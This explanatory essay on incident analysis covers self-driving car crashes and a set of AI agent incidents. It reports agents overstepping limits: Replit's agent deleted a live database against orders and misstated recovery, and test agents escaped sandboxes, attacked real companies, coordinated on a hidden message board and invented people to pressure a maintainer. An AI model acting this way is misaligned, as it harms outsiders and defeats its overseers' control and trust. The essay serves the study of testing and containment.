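After a deployed system does serious harm, investigators can trace how it happened and sometimes whether the developers had tested anything similar. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an incident as a chain of causes in which training and design choices make an agent prone to some error, outside conditions trigger it, and the agent then misreads the situation, decides badly or acts wrongly. Public reports usually cover the conditions and the error in detail but include much less about earlier tests.

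### Vehicle incidents

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News. The car's human operator was looking down, towards her phone. WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

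Uber's design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although people do this every day. The death also would not have happened if the operator had been watching. This finding about the design doesn't establish which scenarios Uber had simulated. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months, then resumed them with two people in each car.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the car had failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck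 and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that these errors led the car to move on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but the car applied that rule to a rare kind of collision. Exponent's explanation doesn't establish whether Cruise had simulated a car with someone underneath it. A simulator that ended each run at contact would not have included the dragging.

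In its recall notice the next month, Cruise estimated that, without a software fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. The chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so road testing on that scale would probably not have produced one.

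California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the state did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

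Waymo's cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. By Waymo's account, the cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. However, they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they sent so many requests at once that the replies came late and cars blocked the streets. The same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo paused its service and later changed the software to account for widespread outages.

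Waymo mentions no earlier test of a citywide power cut in its account. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have reproduced the failure, because it arose from the queue of cars waiting for help.

The same month, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they could pass a school bus that had stopped for children. Outsiders had found the problem, first from a video in Atlanta in September and then from cameras on Austin's buses, which recorded about 20 illegal passes that autumn. Waymo updated the software in mid-November, but the Austin school district continued to record violations. The recall notice describes the fault but not what Waymo's school bus tests contained.

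Stopped school buses are common, but the rare event, a child stepping out as the car passes, had not happened yet. Crash statistics would not have shown this risk, because the cars hit nothing.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs for its users. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data were unrecoverable, but he restored them.

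Lemkin's posts and the response from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, do not describe what Replit had tested. The setup let the agent treat live data like disposable development data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

Uber's car was on a test run when it killed Herzberg. Uber knew a road test could hurt people, so it put an operator in the driver's seat. Testers of software agents mostly relied on sandboxes instead, and in 2026 several discovered that agents had attacked real systems during tests.

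#### Anthropic: a connection left open

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, covering seven runs by four Claude models. In each run, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error in the environment had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In four others, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

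Anthropic says its earlier tests never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. As far as the testers knew, the environment also excluded the real internet.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do real harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

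In this incident, the model called the real internet a test and behaved worse, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. This behaviour also makes it hard to build a better test. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to infer what they would do on the real internet.

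#### The UK AI Security Institute: a connection opened on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

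In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

AISI's test produced these events. Its risk assessment was out of date because AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This mistake only partly explains the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

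#### OpenAI: agents that got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident during ExploitGym, an evaluation made up of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be offline, but they reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

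The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they set up a shared message board and divided the work. A test that examined one agent at a time would have missed this. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. Many agents already had the correct answer but carried on for days because they wrongly believed OpenAI's grader would check how they had found it.

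Training had contained warning signs that OpenAI did not recognise before the incident. When its researchers went back through the records, they found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

Models from two other developers behaved similarly that summer. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and researchers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had used an unintended internet connection to look up answers.

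#### More runs, more exposure

These incidents complicate the usual advice to run more tests. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider, a test of 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. More runs tighten the upper bound on the failure probability, but they also add to the expected harm, especially since evaluators often switch off the safeguards that ordinary users get.

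Evaluators have since started to test the containment itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied mostly on the configuration of the environment as its one layer of defence, and that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. AISI is adding live monitoring and will require testers to justify internet access. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible, delayed training runs and began building more isolated sandboxes.

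Containment tests have the same statistical limits as other tests, and a more capable model may find a way out that an earlier model couldn't.

### Discovery in old logs

Investigators found some of these events within days and others only after months.

| Event in 2026 | Began | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI agents' use of Hugging Face credentials | 10 July | 19 July | 9 days |
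| OpenAI agents' first message to one another | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's four incidents | January | August | about 7 months |

AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert. OpenAI could have acted earlier, because one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't grasp the significance of this behavior, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

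OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, including the one with the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

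The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to test a search method well. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The result is even weaker evidence if the researchers designed the search with those incidents in mind.

Outside researchers found other episodes in public records. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), one group found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said it had treated misalignment largely as a research question and still needed standards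 for reporting incidents. Fortune (2026) then reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them, along with a new process for reporting problems inside the company. OpenAI also admitted that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Two months after the first disclosure, the company was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity, according to two people briefed on the matter who are cited in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026).

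*OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of at least four attempted breaches in May and June by agents doing ordinary data gathering. One agent reached unpublished files of Australia's Medicare statistics service, though officials have found no evidence that it reached patient records. Australia complained that OpenAI took about three months to notify it. These cases weaken earlier reassurances from AISI, which in August saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests, and from Anthropic, which in September thought it unlikely when nobody had asked the model to conduct a cyberattack.

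Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, some on American government websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that it notified each agency involved. It does not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily check its assessment.

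### Case reports as evidence

The AISI incident is a single case, but it is documented well enough to prove that an agent can invent people to deceive a stranger. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the rate depends on which runs are counted in the total.

Anthropic found seven runs in its widest search, a rate of one in 69 million transcripts. Six of the seven were in the first search, where the rate was about one in 24,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also examines AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of more than 10 million, and none of them is an estimate of the risk for an ordinary user.

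The one-in-five figure is uncertain even for AISI's own conditions. If the 43 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 10% to 36%. But one agent left instructions and accounts in public for others, and later agents used them, so one run could make another more likely to go wrong.

A rise in recorded incidents doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become more dangerous. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. If the list doubled in a year, agents might have become more dangerous, more people might be using them, or investigators might have searched more logs. Anthropic similarly warns that the failure rates its researchers find by deliberate search are only rough, and that one model can look safer than another because nobody has found the version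 of the scenario that makes it fail.

The available cases are also a biased sample. A company with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents and so appears safer. Companies choose what an inquiry covers. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the 2023 crash, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Press summaries lose more information. Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and concluded that four were probably written by people who had not read it.

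Hindsight makes omissions look more obvious than they were. Suppose a safety team lists 1,000 possible disasters, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that year. There is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, and an investigator who finds it on the list may conclude that the team ignored a clear warning. The investigator would have to read the other entries to see that nothing distinguished this one. OpenAI's researchers disclosed that they used what they had learned from the incident to improve the monitor that searched earlier training records, so the warning signs it found were harder to see at the time.

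Some of the omissions could have been noticed beforehand. OpenAI could have seen from its own records that no model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and a team had already seen agents using the internet when they were supposed to be offline. San Francisco has earthquakes, so a citywide power cut was foreseeable. Anthropic would have found it much harder to predict the full combination of circumstances in its case, but it could have checked whether the sandbox had an internet connection without predicting what Claude would do with one.
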